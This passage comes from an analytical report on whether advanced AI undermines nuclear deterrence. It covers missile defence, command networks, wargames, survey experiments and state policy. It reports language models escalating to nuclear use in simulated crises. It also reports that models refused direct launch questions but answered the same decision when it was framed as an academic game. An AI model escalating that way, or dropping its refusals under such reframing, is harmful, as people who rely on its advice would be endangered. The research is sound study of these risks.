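| 1% | about 1.7 to 1 | about 0.2 to 1 |

A tenfold cut therefore inverts the ratio only if the first strike destroys at least about 95 percent of the missiles. The table includes only one generation of satellites. Replacing them for 20 years would multiply the ratios by about four, and the attacker would also need more warheads to aim at the new silos. The ratios would fall if the retaliator fired its surviving missiles at different times, because the attacker would need fewer satellites to intercept them.

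Pimpale's own plan, about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, leads to a similar conclusion. At CBO's price they would cost $2.2 trillion, plus $440 billion a year for replacements. A tenfold price cut would reduce this to $220 billion and $44 billion a year. The annual cost would then be less than the $68 billion the president requested for missile defense outside Golden Dome in fiscal 2027. By CBO's proportions, these satellites could engage about 130 missiles at once. That might stop the remnants of a large force after a very good first strike, but not an intact force of several hundred missiles. Pimpale is right that missile defense makes the scheme viable, but only for an attacker that has already disabled nearly all of the opposing force. A single submarine in an unexpected place could launch more warheads than the strike planner had allowed for.

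Guetlein has publicly accepted the cost-ratio argument, telling senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons cannot work over the long term, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*.

### What the other side could do in the meantime

An attacker would have to build all this while its rival watched, and Pimpale estimates that this would take a country with a sufficient AI lead two to five years. Even Golden Dome's more conventional parts are slow to field. An August 2026 Congressional Research Service analysis suggests that producing interceptors, activating units and choosing bases will each take several fiscal years, according to a summary on the legislative site Legis1.

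This creates a problem for Pimpale's argument, because the easiest version of the attack depends on surprise. A state that saw tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit could respond most cheaply by keeping more submarines at sea and moving its mobile missiles out of their garrisons, neither of which requires new technology. In the table, raising the share of missiles that survive from 5 to 50 percent helps the retaliator as much as building ten times as many. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise some of its weapons, for instance by hiding nuclear warheads in what looked like an orbiting data center. He recognizes that one spy could expose a secret plan and that an open one would give the rival time to respond, but he thinks the attacker's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce the next.

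Buying more missiles may also be enough against a shield alone. CBO judged that Russia or China could overwhelm the hypothetical system it studied with the forces they have now. The Arms Control Association's *Doubling Down on a Strategic Blunder* argues that nuclear rivals can add and improve missiles more cheaply and quickly than anyone can add defenses. According to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025), the Soviet Union found a way during the Cold War to overwhelm President Reagan's planned shield for five percent of the shield's cost. Nobody could check that figure because the United States never built the shield.

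Pimpale thinks the retaliator would eventually lose such a competition if each new silo cost more than the missiles or interceptors needed to defeat it. The table suggests this is possible for silos, but a retaliator that expected it would buy something other than silos. Pimpale writes that the weaker side could also seek a treaty, which the leader would have little reason to sign, or try to slow the leader's AI program. An attacker would also have to worry about third countries, because destroying China's or Russia's forces would leave the other's intact, and Britain and France are committed by treaty to treat an attack on the United States as an attack on themselves. Pimpale doubts Britain and France would follow through, but the attacker could not be sure.

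These steps would cost money, and keeping forces on alert or relying on launch on warning would raise the risk of accidental war. The evidence supports a limited version of Pimpale's claim: AI could make it much more expensive for a lagging state to stay survivable, especially one that has few submarines or relies on silos. It does not show that a well-funded rival a year or two behind would lose its ability to retaliate.

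### What an attacker would have to cut

A retaliatory force also needs a working command network, which Wohlstetter listed as a hurdle separate from survival. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that weaknesses in these networks undermine the common view that second-strike capability is easy to obtain.

To launch on warning, a state has to detect the attack, get the information to its leaders, work out who is attacking, choose a response, send the order and fire. The missiles then have to fly a safe distance from their silos. Since a long-range missile is in the air for only about half an hour, delaying any step by ten or fifteen minutes could be enough for an attacker to catch the silo missiles on the ground. Against submarines, a delay helps only if the attacker can find them in the meantime.

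Different nuclear forces depend on different communication channels. Pimpale mostly describes the American network because less public information is available about the others. Silos can receive orders through buried cables. Burying cable is cheap, and cutting it takes a nuclear explosion at ground level or below, so protecting the cables clearly costs less than attacking them. Past a certain point, hitting the silos takes the attacker fewer resources than cutting the cables. Pimpale found no public evidence that any country has a deep cable network reserved for nuclear orders, but a worried government could build one fairly quickly.

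Submarines are harder to reach because seawater absorbs most radio waves. The United States uses very low frequencies, which a submarine can receive a few tens of meters below the surface. The transmitters on land are large and easy to destroy. Backup aircraft can transmit from a long trailing antenna, but they broadcast at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1,800 for the land stations. An enemy with its own transmitters could therefore jam their signals. The aircraft also stopped flying around the clock in 1991, so a surprise attack might destroy them on their runways.

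Mobile launch crews rely heavily on satellites, and the United States has 11 military communications satellites in very high orbits for this kind of work. A weapon fired from the ground would take so long to reach them that it would reveal the attack, so an attacker would have to place weapons near the satellites beforehand. One answer is to use many more satellites. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman of the US Space Force, who asked how many satellites an enemy would need to shoot down if nuclear command were spread over 400 of them.

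Killing the leaders would gain an attacker only limited time, because every major nuclear power has some backup arrangement. Pimpale guesses that handing over launch authority would take five to 15 minutes, and that the attacker would gain about ten. Striking a capital would also kill far more civilians than the rest of the attack and leave nobody able to surrender. He concludes that an attacker could probably delay orders to submarines and mobile missiles, but that cutting off the silos might not be feasible against a state that had prepared. British submarines carry letters in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if the government no longer exists, so a submarine might still fire after losing contact with home.

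### Old technology and AI hackers

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think the ability to retaliate may survive even very advanced AI because it depends on simple technology. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and missiles use microprocessors for guidance but could work with 1950s technology. The weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, and a submarine is essentially a metal tube hidden in a large ocean. If this holds, a country that wins the race to AGI would not "rule the world." It could win proxy wars and push its rivals out of distant regions, but it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state. This contradicts Tan's assumption that the loser of such a race would be left with almost nothing.

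Goldstein and Salib's argument is stronger for the weapons than for the systems that support them. Even if a bomb contains no computer, someone still has to detect the attack and send a launch order, and they suggest that AI might attack the systems that transmit those orders. They also list the weapons' locations among the country's most closely guarded secrets, which is true of submarines at sea but not of silos.

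Goldstein and Salib expect governments to adapt if they begin to doubt their arsenals. The American president could share the authority to launch, so that one assassination would not delay a response. More countries might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. A weak state could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent. Goldstein and Salib call these strategies extraordinarily dangerous. According to an interview with a retired Soviet officer that Pimpale cites, Soviet planners considered automatic launch but decided that the risk of accidental war was too great.

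Isolation, rather than age, protects a command network from hackers, since old software is almost certainly full of flaws. Many nuclear command systems have no connection to the internet, so an attacker needs a person or a device on the inside. An attacker also cannot practice on the real system without risking discovery, and the defender can fix whatever it discovers. Isolation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet virus reached Iranian nuclear equipment that was not online. Pimpale thinks AI has more direct leverage here than on any other part of launch on warning, because the work is almost entirely software and intelligence, but that success is also hardest to guarantee here. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to hack warning systems outright, and more likely to be able to confuse or delay them.

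The United States is replacing some of this old equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that moving from analog to digital systems could make the network faster and more resilient but also expose it to new attacks through computers, space and the radio spectrum. Arguments based on the equipment's age will therefore become less reliable as modernization proceeds.

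AI models have meanwhile become better at hacking very quickly. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had three OpenAI models attack a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. The two newer models took control of the network in every run they completed, and the older one never did. The newest needed a median of about 15 hours and $168.

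This test is weak evidence about the vulnerability of nuclear command. The network ran ordinary Windows software with automated protection but no security team. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. The task was also much easier than a first strike would require, because the models only had to get into one network eventually. An attacker planning a first strike would have to enter several isolated systems built with equipment unfamiliar to outsiders, stay hidden for months, and then block warnings or orders within the same few minutes.

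The result matters more for the companies that build and maintain nuclear systems, because their office networks probably look much more like the simulated one. An intruder there could steal designs, learn which employees have access, or tamper with equipment before anyone installs it. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and unlike attackers, they can test the real system.

An attempt to sabotage a warning network could be dangerous even if it failed. Software hidden in the network might be there to spy or to disable it before an attack, and a government that found the software during a crisis could not easily tell which. Wargames have tested how leaders respond in that situation.

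## Wargames, survey experiments and language-model simulations

A government that found hostile software in its nuclear command network during a crisis might launch early, while it still could, or hold back because it no longer trusted its own weapons. No government is publicly known to have faced that choice, so researchers have put similar choices to people in wargames and surveys, and more recently to language models. These methods let researchers change one fact about a crisis and keep everything else the same.

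### Hacking the other side's command network

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same wargame with 115 teams, 580 players in all, for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). About 70 percent of the players were Americans, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country whose neighbor was trying to take a border region. The two countries had equal forces, including nuclear weapons. In the uprising scenario, the neighbor stirred up a revolt in the region and declared the region its own. In the invasion scenario, it attacked, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from a list of 16 actions. Nobody played the neighbor, so every team faced the same events.

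The researchers randomly assigned the teams to groups that differed only in whether they had an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit was a way into the neighbor's nuclear command network that would probably stop the neighbor from launching for an unknown length of time. Teams with the vulnerability learned that the neighbor had the same kind of access to their own network.

| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert after the uprising | Used nuclear weapons after the invasion |
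|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons after the uprising. After the invasion 9 percent did, and all of those teams had an exploit. If the groups were equal in size, 21 percent would be about six teams and 11 percent about three, so the difference between those two groups may be due to chance. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is less likely to be. If half of all teams had an exploit, the probability that all nine nuclear attacks would come from that half by chance is less than 1 in 500.

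This is a fairly direct test of MAD, which depends on each side being able to retaliate. A team with the exploit could believe that its neighbor would be unable to retaliate for a while. Teams without it had no such assurance, and none of them used nuclear weapons, even after an invasion.

The exploit also encouraged attacks by other means. Forty-three teams described a counterforce campaign in their invasion plans. Twenty of them planned only to hack the command network, 19 combined hacking with other attacks on the neighbor's nuclear forces, and only four planned such attacks without hacking.

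Players trusted the exploit more than they had reason to. The handouts described the exploit and the vulnerability, and the uncertainty of each, in nearly identical language. After the invasion, 82 percent of the teams that had only an exploit used it, as did 92 percent of those that had both. A little over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players thought hacking was covert and less likely to cause escalation than an air strike. A neighbor that detected the intrusion might well disagree, since it would expect to lose contact with its missiles at the start of a first strike.

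Knowing that their own network was vulnerable did not make teams strike early, although many scholars had predicted it would. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 percent said after the uprising that the vulnerability led them toward nuclear restraint, and 48 percent said so after the invasion. Several said they doubted their own weapons would work. This is weaker evidence about how a government would act if an enemy had just located its submarines. Those submarines could still fire until the attack reached them, whereas a government that suspects hackers are already inside its network cannot count on an early launch working.

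Some vulnerable teams responded more dangerously. One decided to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, which meant a hacker could start a nuclear war. It also decided to tell the neighbor about this policy. Another team planned to announce that every nuclear site could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

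The game probably exaggerates how much hacking would matter. Schneider and colleagues made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, reasoning that if it had no effect, a weaker one would not either. A real nuclear power would also have backup channels. The researchers recommend adding more, because an attacker that doubts its exploit will work has less reason to build a campaign around it.

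### Threats that a computer would carry out

The vulnerable teams wanted automation to protect their ability to retaliate. A state could also automate its launch decision to get its way in a dispute.

MAD normally makes threats of that kind hard to believe, because carrying them out would be suicidal. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives this and the nuclear taboo as the two reasons why nuclear threats are usually poor tools of coercion. However, a computer does not take into account whether launching would be suicidal unless it is programmed to.

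Strategists often compare nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can prevent a crash. Similarly, if an aggressor's leaders hand the launch decision to a computer, only the defender can still avoid war, and only by giving in.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people respond this way. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, people control the launch. In the other, an AI system fires automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO missile launch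 or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | About 39% in both versions |
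| Support for using force despite the threat | Lower if automated | Lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower if automated |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | No significant difference |

The wording partly explains why the results for the public differ. Respondents in the 2023 survey were told that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The 2024 surveys left this out because a real system might let a person override the computer. Without that statement, the public still found the automated threat more believable, but the evidence that it made them more willing to back down was no longer strong.

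The members of Parliament were less willing to defy the automated threat, but they did not find it more credible and thought a nuclear attack was no more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz later summarized this work for a wider audience in an article that describes automated threats as both more credible and more effective, without separating the politicians from the public.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. Politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down from something unprecedented. The survey's design may also have contributed, because each politician saw both versions and some may have answered differently simply because the question had changed. Among 117 people, a difference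 of nine percentage points is a net shift of only about ten.

The effect was also modest among the public. In the 2023 survey, 42 to 47 percent of people supported using force, whichever version they read. Automation raised the share who strongly opposed using force from about 11 to 20 percent. These results support the claim that automation could weaken MAD's restraint on coercion, but they do not suggest that most of the public would give in.

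The experiment also gave the aggressor a large advantage by having Western intelligence confirm that the system was on. In a real crisis, the threatening government would have to prove this. It would have good reason to bluff by announcing the system while secretly keeping control, because a false alarm could trigger an active system and lead to its own country's destruction. If the other side suspected a bluff, the threat would again depend on whether a person would choose to carry it out. The defender could also announce an automatic response of its own. Neither side could then back down to avoid disaster, as in a game of chicken where both drivers have thrown away their steering wheels.

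### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The first widely cited studies of language models in simulated conflicts appeared in 2024. Rivera and others had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model was prone to sudden escalation, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons. Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models.

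Those models are now obsolete, and later studies have also changed the method. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play each other over many turns. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with 1,944 warheads and the other with 347 and a larger army. Each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on the enemy's capital and population centers. Both sides moved at the same time, and nuclear-level actions sometimes escalated by accident.

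Payne reports that 20 of the 21 games (95 percent) reached the tactical nuclear threshold. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The threshold covers every action from a limited nuclear strike upward, but two of the higher actions are only threats, and Payne notes that models made such threats three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons may therefore have been used in as few as 17 games (81 percent), which is still a very high share.

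| Model | Games in which it reached the tactical nuclear threshold | Games in which it reached the level of threatening cities | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, only by accident |

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents reduced their own level of escalation after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

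The threat of retaliation seems to have restrained the models only at the top of the scale. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and only in one scenario, whose instructions described a world without MAD: "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." However, the models often used smaller nuclear weapons and seemed to predict that the fighting would stay limited. This resembles the behavior Jervis worried about in states that take limited nuclear war seriously, and it also fits the stability-instability paradox.

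The rules of the game make it risky to conclude more than this. The score measured territory, and each turn the side that chose the more escalatory action took some from the other. Threats against cities counted fully only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave models a reason to use one. The scoring rules that Payne lists subtract no points for civilian deaths. In the game, a small nuclear strike is therefore often a good move, and a leader who makes concessions loses points without gaining any safety. Real leaders under MAD would weigh any territorial gain against the loss of their country.

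Deadlines had a large effect for a related reason. In games without one, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear threshold 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached the threshold every time and won 75 percent. In one deadline scenario, whoever held more territory on the last turn won everything, so a model that was behind had nothing to lose by escalating. Payne acknowledges that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

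Other simulations have the same problem. *Age of LLM*, a benchmark in which two models try to destroy each other's bases, produced no case of mutual destruction. The researchers first called this a failure of deterrence but withdrew that description in *Age of LLM* (2026), because launches in the game are secret and the rules largely prevent mutual destruction. They also observed that no losing model launched early as a precaution, even when it had a working missile silo.

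*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler version of the security dilemma in which each player either attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. Letting the models exchange public messages reduced the share of games that ended in war to 42.5 percent, but early wars remained common. The victim of an attack could not retaliate, so the game resembles a rivalry between two vulnerable forces, and its results are not evidence against MAD.

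### Asking the same question five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis, and asked eight models from American and Chinese companies to recommend one of a few options. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. They asked every question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

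The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the added sentences. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, because a weaker country may have better reasons to threaten early nuclear use. Of the answers they reviewed in which a model advised China, a quarter mentioned the country's no-first-use policy. Telling the models that the country's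 survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant increase for the others.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It reached the tactical nuclear threshold in 64 percent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Payne's much higher rate presumably also reflects his scoring and instructions. Repetition matters in real crises as well. If one answer in 50 is dangerous, a government that asks for advice every day is much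 more likely to receive dangerous advice than one that asks once.

Escalation rates can be even lower when models have different options. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), an earlier study by Payne, models facing international disputes could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions.

Neither Payne's crisis game nor the benchmark was designed to isolate the effect of retaliation. To do that, a researcher would have to run the same model through the same crisis twice, once against a rival that could retaliate after an attack and once against a rival that could not. Schneider and colleagues came close to this with human players. Without such a test on models, the benchmark's low rate of nuclear use could be due to the threat of retaliation, the nuclear taboo or training that discourages violent answers.

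### From a player's move to a leader's choice

People in an experiment know that their decisions will not kill anyone. A good wargame can partly make up for this. Schneider and colleagues quote Schelling's recollection that players came to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real." In their own wargame, one team removed its head of state from office for pushing to use nuclear weapons. Survey respondents have less time to decide and less at stake. The politicians in the British survey put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 39 percent whichever version they read. A cabinet that believed this would face an extreme emergency, and it is hard to know whether its members would make the same choices as they did on a questionnaire.

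Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Leaders who are afraid may be more careful than players, as Payne thinks Kennedy and Khrushchev were in 1962. But they may also be quicker to believe that an attack is coming, and that fear makes vulnerable forces dangerous. The comparison between teams with and without an exploit is more reliable than the percentages, because both groups faced the same low stakes.

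Language models add a further problem because their answers depend heavily on wording. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons, so it has no retaliation to fear. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, though the choice of language should not change a real government's view of whether it can survive retaliation.

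Models are also trained on writing about nuclear strategy, including a large Cold War literature on limited nuclear war. When a model's stated reasons for a move use Schelling's or Kahn's terms, this may show only that their work was in its training data, so it is weak evidence that their theories describe how leaders behave. Comparisons with people would help, but few exist. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with human participants in the same simulated crises and finds that both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Some of the escalation in these simulations may therefore come from the scenarios, which tend to get worse, rather than from anything peculiar to models.

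Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. They are more likely to influence a leader's choice through the options and assessments that aides prepare with them. In that role, inconsistency may matter as much as aggression. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the benchmark's escalation questions. On 24 percent of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so whether a president saw a recommendation to threaten nuclear war could depend on which run an aide used.

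## How nuclear-armed states have behaved as military AI spreads

Governments' choices about nuclear forces are better evidence than wargames of whether leaders trust their forces to survive an attack, since governments, unlike players, face serious consequences for what they choose. But these choices are hard to interpret, because a government that fears for its missiles may buy the same weapons as one that wants prestige or is preparing for a conventional war.

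### Confidence and automation

Horowitz proposes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states more confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to automate nuclear functions in dangerous ways. A confident state gains little from a faster or more automatic response and would risk accidents to get it. A state that expects to lose its leaders or its missiles in the first minutes of a war may accept that risk. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted than the United States. Regime type could matter too, since an autocrat who distrusts his officers may prefer machines that cannot disobey.

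The danger also depends on how much people trust the technology, and Horowitz expects that trust to change in three stages. In the first, users overestimate the technology and accept its answers over better evidence, a habit known as automation bias. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft because they trusted the system's mistaken identification. In the second, disappointment makes people trust the technology too little even as it improves. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War, for instance, preferred muzzle-loading guns even though repeating rifles were already reliable. In the third, experience brings expectations into line with performance.

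A government in the first stage might trust a warning algorithm that has learned only from simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to train it on. In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko showed American missiles on their way, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. A government in the second stage might refuse software that could have caught such an error. Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust may be a useful safeguard in attack warning.

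There is little public evidence about AI in nuclear command. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) assumes that it mostly does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and not targeting or advising leaders in a crisis. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in planning and intelligence analysis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command. These accounts are compatible if the race is mainly over tools that process information. Militaries seem more cautious about AI in nuclear command than in conventional war.

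Any test of the hypothesis therefore has to rely partly on older kinds of automation. It also needs evidence about a state's confidence that is independent of its automation, or the argument is circular.

### Perimetr

The Soviet Union is the best case to study because archives show what its officials feared. By most accounts, its Perimetr (or Perimeter) system monitored for signs of a nuclear attack and then tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders and launched rockets that transmitted the order to fire. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

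The hypothesis fits Perimetr well. Soviet early warning was weak, only one man could authorize a launch, and some officials doubted that enough missiles would survive an attack. Prestige does not explain the system, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. Distrust of officers does not explain it either, because leaders who mainly feared disloyalty would probably not have given local commanders launch authority.

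But even a government this worried kept people in the chain and, according to the retired Soviet officer mentioned earlier, rejected fully automatic launch as too dangerous. Perimetr may also have added one danger while reducing another, since a leader who believed that retaliation would follow his death could wait for proof of an attack, whereas one without that assurance would have more reason to launch on warning.

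North Korea, which Kristensen and Korda estimate has around 60 warheads, may be a current example of automated nuclear retaliation. A 2022 law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system, though "automatic" may refer to standing orders to officers rather than to a machine.

### Poseidon

Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and no crew. It reportedly has a range of 10,000 kilometers and a maximum depth of 1,000 meters (Nilsen 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). President Putin said in October 2025 that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the torpedo's reactor had run for the first time. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed to carry Poseidon, can reportedly carry six. It was supposed to enter service in 2020 but began sea trials in August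 2026.

Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, but it ordinarily adds very little to Russia's ability to retaliate. Three submarines could carry 18 torpedoes, while the US military credits Russia with 2,600 warheads for its strategic forces. The torpedoes would matter only if an American first strike and missile defenses had stopped nearly everything else. Andropov considered such weapons in the 1980s with that possibility in mind. Russia's new nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, would also help Russia get around missile defenses. Russia says the missile flew 14,000 kilometers in a test in October 2025.

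Other motives probably contributed. Horowitz points out that Russia is weaker than the United States in conventional forces and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. William Alberque, a former NATO arms-control official, sees Poseidon partly as a tool of psychological pressure, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*. A Russian state television host has urged Putin to use it against Britain. Fear of missile defense best explains why Russia wanted such a weapon, and coercion explains much of the publicity. The long delays suggest that Russia did not consider the weapon urgent.

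Poseidon automates the delivery of a warhead, not the decision to use it. Even at 100 kilometers an hour, a 10,000-kilometer trip would take more than four days, during which Russian leaders might be unable to recall it. Horowitz notes that, in theory, Poseidon could also wait near an enemy's coast for years. That would be much more dangerous, because an armed weapon could malfunction with nobody nearby to intervene.

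### The United States and its allies

The United States has more reason for confidence than any other nuclear power, and it has been cautious about automation. In 2022 it committed to keeping a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in 2025 that AI would speed up decisions but remain subordinate to people. The Air Force also decided against a version of its B-21 bomber that would carry nuclear weapons without a crew.

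This fits the hypothesis, but the policy could have other causes. Commanders like to control their own weapons, and the American military finds it hard to certify AI for any critical system. Strong conventional forces give the United States less reason to depend on a quick nuclear response. France and Britain joined the United States in a 2022 pledge to keep human control of nuclear weapons, although their arsenals are far smaller. Both keep missile submarines at sea at all times, which suggests that confidence depends more on how well a force can hide than on its size. But all three countries are democracies and allies, so comparing them does not show whether the policy comes from confidence, democracy or their alliance.

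American confidence in retaliation has not relaxed the country's nuclear posture in other respects. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The United States is also building Golden Dome. According to Perry World House, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in August 2026 that the country would focus on limited nuclear options that could help it manage escalation. Confidence in retaliation may discourage a government from automating its launch decisions but not from competing for an advantage.

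### China's buildup

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and about 620 in 2026. Since 2020 it has built some 320 silos in three desert fields. In 2022 the Pentagon projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. The Pentagon has not repeated that projection since, although it still expects more than 1,000 by 2030 (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*). Kristensen and Korda think China added only about 20 warheads in 2025. It would have to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030.

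There are good reasons to doubt long-range forecasts of China's arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted a little over 200. China would also need new plutonium to reach 1,500 warheads, which would still be less than half as many as the United States has now.

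*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China is expanding its nuclear force mainly because it fears the force would not survive a first strike. In this account, China has always sized its force against its main adversary. In the 1980s, it stopped expanding the force and producing fissile material once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011, its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they had very few weapons that could reach it. They set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016, because American counterforce weapons and missile defenses threatened the old one.

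China's halt in the 1980s is more convincing evidence of defensive motives than Chinese sources, which are likely to describe its motives that way. A state that wanted prestige or parity would probably have continued. The design of the silo fields also fits Zhang's argument. The fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, and the silos are about three kilometers apart, so an attacker needs at least one warhead for each. China does not seem to have put multiple warheads on the missiles there, which makes them unattractive targets and less useful for a first strike.

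A desire for prestige doesn't explain the silos well, because China has barely acknowledged that they exist. It better explains the September 2025 parade, where China displayed several new nuclear systems. Plans for a regional war best explain China's apparent interest in low-yield warheads. The Pentagon believes China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, and that the medium-range missiles intended to carry them are accurate enough to use in a regional war. Such weapons would add little to China's ability to retaliate against American cities.

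Carnegie Endowment research from 2024 examines whether China still holds to its traditional, limited aim of nuclear stability. The Chinese government says it keeps the "minimum" force it needs but has never said how large that is. Kristensen and colleagues list several motives for China's missile silos, including prestige. They also argue that China could already count on being able to retaliate, because its mobile launchers are spread among tunnels across vast mountain areas. If so, either Chinese leaders have less confidence in the tunnels than outside experts do, or they want more than the ability to retaliate.

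### Launching on warning

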